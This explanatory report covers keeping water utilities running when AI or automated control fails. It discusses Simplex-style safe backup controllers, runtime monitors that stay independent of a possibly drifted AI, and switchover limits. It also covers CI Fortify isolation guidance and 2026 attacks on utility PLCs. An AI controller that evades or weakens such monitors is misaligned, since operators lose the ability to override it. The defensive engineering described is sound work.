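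The remedy is for the controller to measure the operator's setting while a person has control and keep resetting its stored term to *I* = *u*ₘₐₙᵤₐₗ − Kₚ*e*, here 40 − 8 = 32. When the controller returns to automatic, its first output is 8 + 32 = 40, so the valve stays still. The stored term then grows normally, and the controller closes nearly two-thirds of the gap in about 23 minutes. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes this method for the company's controllers, which can track either the operator's setting or a "tieback" signal from a separate hand station.

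A related method, back-calculation, corrects the stored term continuously:

d*I*/d*t* = Kᵢ*e* + (*u*ₐcₜᵤₐₗ − *u*)/*T*

The time *T* sets how fast the correction works. With *T* at one minute, the valve in the example would still jump, but by only 0.8 percentage points. *Development of Anti-windup PI Control and Bumpless Control Transfer Methodology* uses back-calculation to counter windup and tracking to handle the change of mode in a nuclear reactor's feedwater control.

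Tracking works only if the controller receives the valve's actual position. The course notes *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer* recommend measuring it in the field where possible. If a technician moves the valve by handwheel and no sensor reports it, the controller tracks its own last command, and the valve jumps when automatic control resumes. Someone also has to turn tracking on, as MathWorks tells users of its simulation software.

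Some people use "bumpless" for a system that also changes the target to the current measurement. In a question published by ISA, the automation engineers' society, an engineer says that nearly everyone in his plants uses the word this way. In the town, such a system would change the target to 160, and the works would send out 960 cubic metres a day less than before until somebody noticed. Writing down the old target is an easy precaution when a fallback may last days.

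### A simple controller standing by

A person may not notice a bad AI command in time, so the first takeover often has to be automatic. Engineers usually use the Simplex architecture for this. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can guarantee is safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which controller to use. Engineers first used the architecture to test complex new controllers and to update controllers on running equipment.

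*Using simplicity to control complexity*, a set of slides on work by the computer scientist Lui Sha, gives the basic rule. A complex controller normally runs the plant, while a monitor checks that the plant stays in states from which a simple controller can keep it stable. If the plant is about to leave those states, the simple controller takes over. Aerospace engineers call the wider approach runtime assurance, and *GURU* (2026) traces its use in flight control and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to limit a learned controller's authority, because completely verifying a realistic learned system is not yet feasible.

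Simplex backs up the AI with a different method instead of a second copy of the AI. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that conventional redundancy remains vulnerable to the correlated and design-level faults common in learned components. Simplex avoids many of these faults because its backup works differently. The town already has a suitable backup, the fixed-level program underneath its AI. Strictly, engineers should verify that program first, which few small utilities could afford. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) proposes a version of Simplex that relies on checks made while the system runs, so the backup doesn't have to be verified in advance.

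### Choosing the limit

US and Australian agencies advise operators to set thresholds for reverting to non-AI systems, and the monitor needs an actual number. Engineers can find it by working backwards from the worst acceptable outcome. Suppose the town must always keep 500 cubic metres in its tower for firefighting. Demand can reach 400 cubic metres an hour for three hours, while the pump delivers 300. Up to 15 minutes may pass between the water crossing the limit and the pump starting, and the level sensor may read 50 cubic metres too high. The monitor must then switch at

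500 + (400 − 300) × 3 + 400 × 0.25 + 50 = 950 cubic metres,

or 38% of a full tower. Above that level the AI can wait for cheap electricity.

The limit depends heavily on what engineers can show about the backup. If they can rely on only 200 cubic metres an hour from the pump, the limit rises to 1,250 cubic metres, or 50%, and the AI loses much of its room to save money. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for mobile robots. Its system has several safe controllers and calculates a safe region for current conditions as it runs. The system kept the robots safe when the researchers injected faults. The town could similarly use a lower limit at night, when demand is small, if it raised the limit early enough to refill the tower for the morning.

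Limits also go out of date. If new housing and a factory raise peak demand by a fifth, to 480 cubic metres an hour, the correct limit becomes 1,210. A monitor still set at 950 would switch too late, so the same rise in demand would make the AI's targets wrong and weaken the protection against them. Staff should recalculate the limit whenever they retrain the model.

A cautious limit causes more false switchovers. A monitor that checks every five minutes makes about 105,000 checks a year, so if one reading in 10,000 is a false alarm, it will switch needlessly about ten times a year. Requiring two bad readings in a row would nearly eliminate these switches if the errors were independent, but it would delay a switchover by five minutes and add about 33 cubic metres to the limit. It would not help with a stuck sensor, which gives the same wrong reading every time. The monitor also needs a gap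 between the level at which it takes control from the AI and the level at which it gives control back, or it may switch back and forth.

False switchovers matter because staff who see many of them may disable the monitor. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of this problem in two live trials by DeepMind, Google and the cooling company Trane. The engineers gave the AI 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. Some limits conflicted, which at times left the AI with no permitted action, and some were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too. The engineers had to revise the limits with Trane and the building managers, who had never had to write them down so precisely.

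A limit on the water level cannot detect every problem, so *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a second trigger, an uncertainty monitor.

### Why the monitor must not depend on the AI

An AI's estimate of its own confidence can help reject doubtful actions, but it cannot be the monitor. A model that has drifted may report high confidence when it is wrong, and a fault that corrupts its targets may corrupt its confidence estimate too. The monitor should run its own short program on separate hardware. It should also get the tower's level from a separate sensor, such as a pressure switch on the pipe, so that one false reading does not affect both the AI and the monitor.

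The monitor must also treat a lack of new targets from the AI as a failure, since the PLC would otherwise keep using the last target after the AI crashed. An expiry time on each target, such as 15 minutes, prevents this.

Complete separation gives the AI controller no information about which actions would trigger a switchover to the safe controller. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, that reduces unnecessary switchovers by sending limited information from the safe controller to the AI controller. This seems acceptable for a utility. Sending information from the AI controller to the safe side is riskier, because the monitor could come to rely on it.

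### How Google and Yokogawa hand back control

Google's system for cooling data centres had much of this structure when it took direct control in 2018. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that an AI in the cloud read thousands of sensors every five minutes and chose settings. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against the operators' limits. The data centre's control system then checked them against its own limits. If the AI broke a safety limit, the system moved smoothly and automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI mode at any time. The data centre's check is more valuable for fallback than the AI's because it ran outside the AI. Google kept the limits narrow at first and accepted smaller savings, though these still grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months.

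In Luo and colleagues' two later trials, at a university and a mixed-use commercial building, the conventional program controlled the cooling by default, and the AI could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control went back automatically if the AI broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Either side could also disable the AI by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the AI could return. Requiring the switch stops the system from going back and forth and makes somebody look at the cause. The AI used 9% and 13% less energy than the conventional program at the two sites. However, the conventional program was an ordinary set of rules that sometimes broke the limits itself, so it was not the verified backup that Simplex requires.

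According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), these trials were two field experiments and did not lead to an established rollout. It is less clear whether Google still uses its own system. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes it as still running, but Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* discusses the company's data centre efficiency without mentioning AI control of cooling. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says the industry's best-known benchmark is still Google's 2016 result of up to 40%, from when staff carried out the AI's recommendations.

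Yokogawa's first chemical plant is better documented, but most of the information comes from Yokogawa. The plant, in Yokkaichi, Japan, is now owned by ENEOS Materials and has a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes because conventional automation could not control them well. Yokogawa (2022) announced that reinforcement learning had controlled the column for 35 days. Yokogawa (2023) reported that ENEOS formally adopted the system after a field test of almost a year.

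*How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, describes how the AI was trained on a simulator and then spent six months making suggestions, which operators reviewed and entered if they accepted them, before it was given direct control. Once in control, the AI had to stay within fixed limits, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks remained active. ENEOS says the system has run for more than four years without model-related problems and that the plant uses about 40% less steam than under manual control.

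Handback at Yokkaichi depends more on people than it did in the cooling trials. Operators can stop the AI and return to the plant's distributed control system, its equivalent of SCADA and PLCs. Yet during the 35-day test, some of them phoned a manager to ask whether they were allowed to do so when the AI moved the valves in ways they had not thought of, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. A stop button is less useful if operators are unsure whether they may press it, so a plant should settle that before the AI takes control.

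The plant's staff describe stopping the AI as simply going back to normal operation, which for these two valves meant a person making adjustments about 96 times a day. The interlocks can keep the column safe in the meantime, but the butadiene's purity would again depend on operators doing work that the AI has done since 2022.

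## How much service can be kept up by hand, and for how long?

One operator can adjust two valves 96 times a day, but a utility has machines all over town, and some of them can't wait. Staff who take over by hand have to notice the failure, decide what to do, travel to the equipment and operate it before the failure does harm. The basic test is

time to detect + decide + travel + act < time until harm

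Both sides count from the moment the equipment fails, which may be long before anybody notices.

If the example town's water pump stops, staff notice within 60 minutes, take 30 to decide what to do, 45 to drive there and 45 to get the pump running in "hand". The whole response takes up to three hours. A full tower lasts 12 hours at average demand, so the pump would be running again well before the tower emptied.

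The tower may not be full, though. The limit of 950 cubic metres worked out earlier, which lets an AI run the tower down to 38%, is based on the pump starting within 15 minutes. If the pump fails with the tower at that limit at the start of the morning peak, when the town uses 400 cubic metres an hour, the tower will be empty in less than two and a half hours. To give people three hours and still keep 500 cubic metres for firefighting, the tower must hold 500 + 3 × 400 = 1,700 cubic metres, or 68% of its capacity. A town that counts on its staff as a backup must therefore give up some of the AI's savings.

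Detection time is usually the least certain part of the total response time. If an attacker has falsified the screens and somebody reads the pressure gauge only once per eight-hour shift, the failure may go unnoticed for eight hours, which brings the total to ten. If the town's demand had grown to 6,000 cubic metres a day, a full tower would last barely long enough.

The nuclear industry has a more formal version of the test. In 2007 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published criteria for actions that operators take outside the main control room after a fire. It had found some plants relying on manual actions it had never approved, instead of proper fire barriers or distance between cables. A timed demonstration can show that an action is feasible, but to show that it is also reliable, the plant has to allow for smoke and noise that a demonstration can't reproduce, differences between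 crews, faulty instruments or radios, and time to recover from a first mistake.

If a manual response is too slow, the utility needs an automatic device or a design that leaves more time. A nuclear standard listed by GlobalSpec covers this choice, including when a safety action may be left to an operator. Some power grid functions act within a fraction of a second, too fast for any crew to perform.

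### Counting the crews

A crew that can keep one sewage station running by hand may be too slow to cover 12. Suppose the controllers at all 12 stations have failed, but the pumps still run when switched to "hand". Each station must be pumped down every two hours to prevent an overflow, and a crew needs 40 minutes to drive to a station and pump it down. One crew can cover 120 ÷ 40 = 3 stations, so 12 stations need four crews. With two people in each crew and three shifts, that is 24 people a day.

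| Situation | Return within | Stations per crew | Crews per shift | People a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal inflow | 2 hours | 3 | 4 | 24 |
| Normal inflow, 20 minutes spare in each round | 2 hours | 2 | 6 | 36 |
| Inflow halved | 4 hours | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Inflow doubled by rain | 1 hour | 1 | 12 | 72 |
| Float switches run the pumps, one check a shift | 8 hours | 12 | 1 | 6 |

The first row has no slack, so one flat tyre causes an overflow. It also leaves out days off. If each person works five shifts a week, the town needs about 34 people to fill 24 places every day.

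Few small utilities have close to that many. In MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026), Philip Stupak of ISC2, an association of cybersecurity professionals, says a small US utility typically has one to three technical staff. Even with field workers helping, the town could probably keep up a round of 12 stations for a few days at most.

An appeal to save water is very useful because it relieves both the water supply and the sewers, where most of the water people use indoors ends up. At half the usual demand, a full water tower lasts 24 hours, and halving the flow into the sewers halves the number of crews needed. The appeal doesn't reduce the rain or groundwater that gets into the sewers. Float switches save even more labour in dry weather and keep working in wet weather, although a pump that breaks down between checks can still cause an overflow.

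### Deciding what to drop

A degraded mode is a planned way of running with less capability, at a service level set in advance. In joint guidance of 28 July 2026, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners advise operators to identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the critical service. They also advise operators to identify critical customers, such as military sites and other lifeline services, and to set a target based on what those customers need, for example in megawatts or gallons a day.

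A water utility can't easily serve only its critical customers. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said at a briefing reported by Cybersecurity Dive that energy and transport operators can choose to serve one customer before another, but water systems aren't designed that way. A town's hospital shares pipes with less critical customers, such as a car wash. Staff could close valves street by street, but it would usually be quicker to reduce everyone's demand and send a tanker to the hospital if its pressure drops.

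The town might set its minimum at 2,500 cubic metres a day, half of normal, which is 125 litres for each resident if businesses use none. It should give up the AI's cost savings first, because that doesn't reduce the water supply. Garden watering and car washing would go next, then the factory's process water. The town should keep disinfection and the firefighting reserve at every level of service. Staff could also put off reading meters and sending bills, though not forever.

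Maintaining a service level also requires supplies such as fuel. If the mains power fails as well, pumping the normal flow takes roughly 35 kilowatts, including pump and motor losses. A diesel generator that produces 3.5 kilowatt-hours per litre would burn about 240 litres a day, so a 1,000-litre tank would last four days. Three months would take almost 22,000 litres, or half that at the minimum service level. The treatment works would need additional fuel.

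Chlorine is easier to store in that quantity. At a dose of 1 milligram per litre, the town uses 5 kilograms a day, or 450 kilograms in three months. But liquid bleach weakens with age, especially in warm weather, so staff have to use up and replace the stock regularly and adjust the dose. A delivery contract is a poor substitute for a stock because CISA and ASD's ACSC expect operators in a crisis to compete for fuel, chemicals, equipment vendors and incident responders.

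Staff need key documents on paper because the usual copies may be on a server that nobody can reach. The pumping station needs its wiring diagram and normal settings, the treatment works needs a table of chlorine doses by flow, and each crew needs a valve map and blank log sheets. Phone numbers should be on paper too. 1898 & Co. also recommends keeping spare components and having workarounds that avoid compromised digital equipment.

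### Three months in isolation

In 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* set a goal that operators of critical infrastructure should be able to isolate their vital operational technology and the systems that support it from the internet and all other networks for three months, while still delivering critical services. The directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, was worried about state-sponsored hackers who get into networks in peacetime so that they can disrupt services in a conflict.

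CISA launched an American version on 5 May 2026. POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* (2026) reports that it calls for "safe operations for weeks to months while isolated". CISA tells operators to assume that phone, internet and vendor connections will be unreliable and that attackers already have some access to the OT. Agencies in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom backed the July guidance, which added technical detail. Operators are not legally required to follow any of this advice.

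The three-month period seems to be a planning tool more than a forecast of how long an attack would last. Heidi Hutchison, the Australian official in charge, says in iTnews' *ASD to critical infra* that a business can disconnect its billing system for a week or two without much trouble, but not for three months. The longer period makes managers work out which systems they need, and it gives them time to plan further if the crisis continues.

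Isolation is not the same as running everything by hand. The town's controllers and SCADA can keep working on their own side of the cut. People have to take over the tasks that used to cross it, which the Australian Signals Directorate expects to include most automated exchanges with other networks. The joint guidance illustrates a graduated plan with a fictitious electricity transmission company that cuts its connections in five steps. The same steps might work like this in the town:

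| Step | What the town loses | What people do instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cut remote workers' access to OT | The contractor and the on-call operator can't log in from home | Someone stays in the control room overnight |
| 2. Cut remote access from the company's own premises | Managers can't open SCADA at their desks | They phone the control room |
| 3. Cut all links between OT and other systems | A cloud-based AI gets no readings and sends no targets | Operators set the tower's levels and copy out readings |
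| 4. Cut lower-priority links to other utilities' OT | A neighbouring utility can't see the flow in a shared main | The two control rooms agree flows by phone or radio |
| 5. Cut OT off completely | Alarms from the sewage stations, which use a mobile network, stop | Crews visit the stations |

The first two steps cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, so the town can take them on a warning alone. Hutchison calls full isolation "probably the last measure of resilience". CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to define the trigger for each step beforehand. Otherwise a night-shift operator may have to decide alone whether a suspicious login justifies cutting off the town's alarms. *Cyber Conservative Operations* proposes similar planned steps for when an attack is imminent, based on the energy sector's practice of running more cautiously when it expects trouble.

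Where the AI runs determines when the town loses it. A model on a server inside the isolated OT could keep setting targets after step 5, but it would be difficult to update, and its targets could become outdated because three months is long enough for demand to shift from a spring pattern to a summer one. This is an inference from how models drift, and CI Fortify is not based on any case of it. Returning to fixed tower levels when isolation begins would avoid the problem but raise the electricity bill.

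### Hidden dependencies

A control room may rely on the office network for small, easily overlooked services. CISA and ASD's ACSC list shared logins, the directories that translate computer names into network addresses, digital certificates, time signals, storage and backups. If a server in the finance department checks operators' passwords, cutting the link to the office network may lock operators out of SCADA. The agencies advise operators to build separate versions of these services inside the OT network. Backup generators should also be inaccessible from less critical networks.

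Some of these dependencies take weeks to appear. A certificate, the digital credential one machine uses to prove its identity to another, may expire on day 40 of isolation, and the two machines then stop communicating. Clocks also drift. One that gains four seconds a day is six minutes fast after three months, and some common login systems reject a difference of more than five minutes by default. A two-hour trial would reveal neither problem. Staff can look up expiry dates beforehand and install a local clock that all the machines follow.

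CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that while systems stay isolated, they miss security updates and outside specialists can see less of what is happening. Staff also start moving data in and out on USB sticks, which can carry malicious software, and the computer that scans the sticks may be missing updates too. Someone may reconnect the networks by accident, so operators have to keep checking that the isolation still holds.

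A data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, can reduce the need for USB sticks. The town could use one to send tower levels to its billing staff or regulator while nothing came back in. It could also keep using a cloud-based AI for advice. The readings would go out through the diode, and an operator would hear the AI's suggestion by phone and decide whether to enter it. Diodes need expert installation because many programs are designed to receive a reply to each message and may fail without one.

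### Sites that can't be cut off

Full isolation works best at a single plant with its own control room. It is harder at the sewage stations because, after step 5, their controllers still run the pumps but no alarm reaches the control room. One crew per shift could check each station every eight hours. If a pump stopped just after a visit, the station would start to overflow two hours later and might keep overflowing for another six before a crew returned.

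More frequent visits would use up the staff. If a visit only to check the pumps takes 30 minutes, checking all 12 stations every two hours takes three crews, or 18 people a day, even though most of the pumps would be working. Even then, a crew might arrive just as the sewage reached the top. Keeping an alarm link is probably safer for the public than cutting it, as long as an intruder can't use it to send commands.

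CISA and ASD's ACSC accept that complete physical isolation may not be feasible for widely spread sites or for services that depend on the internet. They recommend dedicated communication lines where possible. Otherwise, they advise operators to encrypt traffic with a separate device rather than a feature built into the OT equipment, and to treat the phone company's network as potentially hostile. Dividing shared network equipment only by software settings gives weak protection, and the agencies accept it only as an interim step.

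Encryption protects the messages but can't keep the phone network running. On 8 July 2026 an outage at the Australian telecoms company Telstra interrupted calls and data for millions of people and stopped regional trains in Victoria, iTnews reports. The town would need a second route for its sewage alarms, such as its own encrypted radio, or enough people to start the rounds when the mobile network fails.

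### Rebuilding as the other half

Isolation keeps new intruders out but doesn't remove malicious code already inside a controller, which may be set to act weeks later. The second goal of CI Fortify is therefore to be able to rebuild vital systems completely and quickly. The Australian Signals Directorate advises this for cases where an attack begins before isolation or is triggered after it, where isolation is incomplete, or where staff can't be confident that they have removed the intruder or that their ordinary backups are clean.

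To rebuild, staff need tested offline copies of each controller's program and settings, and spare equipment stored near where they will use it. POWER reports CISA's warning that some systems can't be restored without a licensing server, a computer that confirms the customer has paid for the software. The utility may no longer have a connection to that server, so it should ask its vendors in advance for a way to restore those systems without it.

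In the town, 13 controllers run the water pump and the sewage stations. If replacing or reloading each one takes three hours, including travel, the whole job takes 39 hours, or about two and a half days for two technicians working eight-hour shifts. The technicians should start with the sewage stations, because every three returned to automatic operation free one crew from the round. The water pump should probably be left until last, since one person can run it in "hand". The town then needs its 24 people a day for less than a week rather than for three months.

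Buying the same model of controller for every station makes this faster, since one spare fits anywhere and technicians repeat the same procedure. It also lets one attack disable all 12. The float switches are a good reason to accept that risk, because they keep the sewage moving while the technicians work.

Official advice on recovery is less developed than on isolation. MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* reports that in September 2026 CISA and its partners were still assessing how well organisations could isolate and recover, and planned to base their recovery guidance on the results. Until they publish those results, there is little evidence on how many utilities could last three months.

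## What happened when water utilities lost their automation?

Since 2023 several US water utilities have had to work without some of their automation, usually for hours or days rather than the three months that CI Fortify sets as a goal. Staff at small waterworks already do a good deal by hand, which helped. In one month, operators at Maple Plain, Minnesota, made their rounds and took readings, changed chlorine cylinders, collected water samples and maintained the chemical feed pumps (Medina and McArdle 2026, *O & M Report*). When the automation fails, staff also have to do the monitoring and switching that a controller normally does around the clock.

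### Running a waterworks by hand

In the example town, an operator would first read the pressure gauge below the tower to see how much water is left. The pump delivers 300 cubic metres an hour and the town uses about 208 on average, so the pump must run for nearly 17 hours a day. The operator could switch it off twice a day, for about 3 hours 40 minutes each time. The tower would lose roughly 760 cubic metres during each stop, less than a third of its capacity.

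Chlorine needs more attention because the dosing rate has to match the flow. At a flow of 200 cubic metres an hour, a dose of 1 milligram per litre takes 200 grams of chlorine an hour, or about 28 millilitres of 12% bleach a minute. The operator can check the dosing pump's rate by letting it draw from a marked tube for one minute. If the flow halves and nobody turns the pump down, the dose doubles. The easiest way to avoid this is to keep the flow constant and let the tower absorb changes in demand.

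The operator then takes a sample of the treated water, adds a chemical that turns pink if chlorine is present, and compares the colour with a chart. This takes a few minutes. A test for bacteria takes about a day because the bacteria need time to grow in the laboratory. The bacteria test is too slow to guide the dosing, but it largely determines how long a boil-water notice lasts.

Operators need to log every reading with the time. The log replaces the graphs on the SCADA screen, since a single reading of the tower's water level doesn't show whether the tower is filling or emptying. The next shift also needs the log to see when somebody last changed the chlorine dose.

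Some treatment steps are much harder to run by hand. River water often needs a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together so that filters can catch it. The right dose changes when a storm muddies the river. Staff can find the new dose by trying several in jars of water, but this test may take half an hour or more, and they may have to repeat it all night.

Cleaning the filters by hand can be even harder. Staff clean a filter by sending water through it backwards, which means opening and closing several valves in a set order. If a plant has six sand filters and cleans each one every two days, staff must do three cleanings a day. If it has six membrane units that each need a short cleaning every half-hour, they must do 288 a day, or one every five minutes, which no small crew could keep up. Towns with clean well water have the easiest job, so a success there is weak evidence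 that a membrane plant on a river could also run by hand.

### The attacks of late July 2026

CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems that attackers targeted in the US water sector in July 2026, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. Many had a PLC connected directly to a cellular modem. Some of the targeted systems may have lost nothing. At least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI by 30 July, and Food Manufacturing later put the number at 12 or more.

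CISA (2026) warned that operators, vendors or contractors may have installed some of the modems without documenting them, so even a utility with good security might not know that its controllers were exposed. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association said in NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that he had kept remote technology out of his own system because securing it would take too much time and money. Investigators suspected Iran, but the US government had not officially named an attacker at the time of NPR's report.

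The attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses. A controller with a new address may keep running its program, but SCADA still sends messages to the old address and gets no reply, so the site disappears from the operator's screen. Other controllers that need its readings lose them too. In the example town, a pump controller that stopped receiving the tower's level might stop the pump or leave it running, depending on how the contractor had programmed it. The new password prevents staff from changing the address back. These changes probably help explain why CISA reported "sustained manual operations" as well as boil-water notices.

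Victims also told the FBI and EPA about lost pressure and flooding, though the agencies don't say what flooded. The agencies found that the harm depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation, and on other factors such as which of two Rockwell models it had. This is the investigators' judgement, and they give no figures for any of these factors. They therefore advise utilities to practise running by hand, which EPA's "A Day without SCADA" drill is meant to help them do.

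### Four utilities on one night

Four utilities had trouble on the night of 26–27 July or found it the next morning. Three were in Minnesota. The fourth, in Georgia, was still investigating a week later whether an attack had caused the trouble.

| Utility | What failed | For how long | What customers noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plymouth, Minnesota | Communications with 14 sewage stations and two water towers | About a day and a half | Nothing, according to the city |
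| Maple Plain, Minnesota | Some automatic controls | Two days at most | Nothing, according to the city |
| Braham, Minnesota | The well and treatment plant | About two hours from the first public notice | A request to save water |
| Clayton County, Georgia | A pump station | About three hours | Low pressure or dry taps in the north, then a boil-water notice |

Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, lost contact with its sewage stations at about 12:30 a.m. Michael Thompson, the public works director, says in CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026) that the city disconnected its systems from public networks and went to "a full manual operation". Much of this work seems to have been site checks. Thompson says in MPR News' *Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems* (2026) that staff had to go to the stations and towers to make sure they were running properly. City of Plymouth's *Communications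 restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026) reports that the fault affected only equipment that used cellular communications, and that crews restored those communications on Tuesday afternoon.

At the pace assumed for the example town, checking 14 stations takes four crews on every shift. Plymouth brought in extra staff, which a much smaller town might not be able to do. Thompson said sewage could have reached basements if the stations had stopped pumping and nobody had found out quickly.

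Maple Plain's staff kept water and sewer services running with what City of Maple Plain's *Cyber Security Incident* (2026) calls "established contingency procedures". The mayor declared a local emergency that afternoon to get outside help more quickly. Two days later, City of Maple Plain's *Cyber Security Incident-Update 07-29-26* (2026) announced the end of the emergency and said drinking water had never stopped flowing.

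Customers fared worst in Clayton County, near Atlanta, where the water authority serves more than 250,000 people. WABE's *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies* reports that a pump station failed at about 1 a.m. and crews restored pressure by about 4 a.m. The example town's staff would also need three hours to restart their pump, but their tower holds up to 12 hours of water. The northern part of Clayton County probably had too little stored water to last three hours, so it failed the time-to-harm test even with a quick response. The boil-water notice lasted until the next day, when tests came back clear.

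The county's case is also the least certain. On the day it happened, WSB-TV reported a pump station failure and didn't mention an attack. A week later the authority said it was investigating a possible cyberattack, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia water systems were hacked* (2026). Columbus Water Works, elsewhere in Georgia, said intruders had got into its system too, but that service was unaffected. If the cause in Clayton County turns out to be mechanical, the worst result of the four isn't evidence of how well utilities handled the attacks.

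Nearly all the reports of success come from the utilities themselves. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* says that most of the affected utilities kept operating manually, and Michigan officials said that the nine systems attacked in their state were operating safely. Outsiders can check little of this. *Cyberattacks highlight risks to Minnesota drinking water systems* (Carlson, 2026) reports that the state had classified the names of all but four of the 30 or so affected systems as nonpublic. Still, a city's claim that service continued is easier to believe than its account of how smoothly the staff coped, because residents would notice dry taps.

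### How long was Braham down?

Accounts of how long the outage lasted in Braham, a city of about 1,700, range from an hour and a half to most of a day. They differ mostly because they measure different things.

The city announced at 9:34 a.m. on Monday that its water plant was offline, and said just under two hours later that it was working again, according to CBS News' *Cyberattack briefly shuts down Braham water plant*. The plant was back online at 11:25 a.m., 111 minutes after the announcement, according to a city notice quoted in Copia's *Water Week July 2026* (2026), a software vendor's blog post. Mayor Nate George gave MPR News a figure of an hour and a half, which probably covers only the repair. Carlson says the water was back "by Monday night", which is consistent with the time in the notice.

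None of these figures is measured from when the well stopped. An operator noticed on Monday morning that the tower needed water and the well wasn't supplying any. If the attackers turned off the well at about the time Plymouth lost its sewage stations, it was off for nine hours before the announcement and about 11 hours in total.

The tower gave staff time to find and fix the problem. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* reports that it usually holds enough water for two days. At that rate, 11 hours would use less than a quarter of a full tower. But the tower wasn't full that morning, and Fortune (2026) reports that the city asked residents to use as little water as possible for a few hours. With a smaller tower, people could have run out of water before staff fixed the problem.

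How the staff restarted the plant is less clear. NPR says they took manual control of the pump, while ASIS International says they isolated the affected system and restored a backup. They may have done both. If the plant restarted mainly because of the backup, the Braham case is better evidence for keeping clean copies of controller programs than for manual control.

The extra work lasted much longer than the outage. The University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) reported on 4 August that the plant was still disconnected from the internet and that the city's two public works employees were running it "manually instead of remotely". George said nobody could change anything without being inside the plant. This may mean only that they had lost remote access, while the plant's own controllers were still running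 much of the process. Either way, the two employees had to cover a plant they could no longer check remotely.

The attackers in Braham could turn off the well over the network, but they couldn't cause a chemical overdose that way. Kevin Stahl, the city administrator, told Carlson that staff have to be in the plant to change how much of each chemical goes into the water.

### Minot, Arkansas City and Aliquippa

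An attack in Minot, North Dakota, four months before the July attacks, kept staff reading gauges for longer. On 14 March 2026, ransomware (malicious software that typically locks a computer until the victim pays) hit a server at the city's water treatment plant, which supplies about 80,000 people, and disabled the plant's SCADA system. The National Law Review reports that operators read gauges by hand for 16 hours while they removed the compromised system, and that neither the supply nor the quality of the water suffered.

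Minot needed more than two weeks to set up a new server. The National Law Review doesn't explain what the operators used between the end of the 16 hours and the new server's setup. This matters for staff planning because, at one round of the gauges per hour, two shifts can manage the 16 rounds in 16 hours, but two weeks would require 336. Here too, the evidence that all went well comes mainly from the city itself. The city manager disclosed the attack to the city council in a letter dated 31 March, 17 days after it happened, according to DysruptionHub (2026).

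Arkansas City, Kansas, a city of 12,000, switched its water plant to fully manual operation "out of caution" in September 2024, after a cybersecurity incident that the city didn't describe. The city reported no loss of service, but its staff had stopped trusting the automation. Dark Reading's *Kansas Water Plant Pivots to Analog After Cyber Event* reports that the plant opened in 2018 and takes its water from a river. Arkansas City shows that a modern plant can keep the ability to run by hand, which Wright, of Idaho National Laboratory, attributed to utilities' old equipment.

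The move to manual operation may have been more than the situation required. Shawn Waldman, who runs the security company Secure Cyber, told Dark Reading that it puts a lot of strain on employees and should be a last resort. In a breach his company investigated, the team disconnected the infected operator screens and let the plant run as usual. That is easier on the staff but safe only if they have good reason to believe the attackers haven't changed the controllers.

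In 2023, attackers linked to Iran took over an Israeli-made controller at a water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, as part of the campaign against Unitronics devices. They made it display anti-Israel messages. CBS News reports that the utility had to switch from a remotely operated pump to manual operation. The attackers wanted publicity, so the staff learned of the intrusion at once.

### When nobody notices the failure

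Most of these attacks were easy to notice. Staff found a ransom message or a defaced screen, or saw a site vanish from SCADA. Some ordinary faults that staff didn't notice in time have done more harm to customers.

Maple Plain had such a fault on 11 July 2026, 16 days before the attack. A radio link failed between the treatment plant and the site of the water tower and a well, and the alarms that should have reported it were disabled. The town lost water pressure and had to issue a boil-water notice, although tests then found no contamination, according to the City of Maple Plain's *July 11, 2026 Water Incident After Action Report* (2026). In the cyberattack, staff knew early in the morning that something was wrong, and they kept the water flowing. Some corrections the city had made by 17 July may also have helped. The city promised to review the attack as well.

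A similar failure affected three other Minnesota cities in July 2025. The computer controlling a water tower in Golden Valley stopped communicating, pressure fell, and residents there and in New Hope and Crystal had to boil their water for a day, according to FOX 9's *Twin Cities boil water advisory caused by technical failure, low pressure*.

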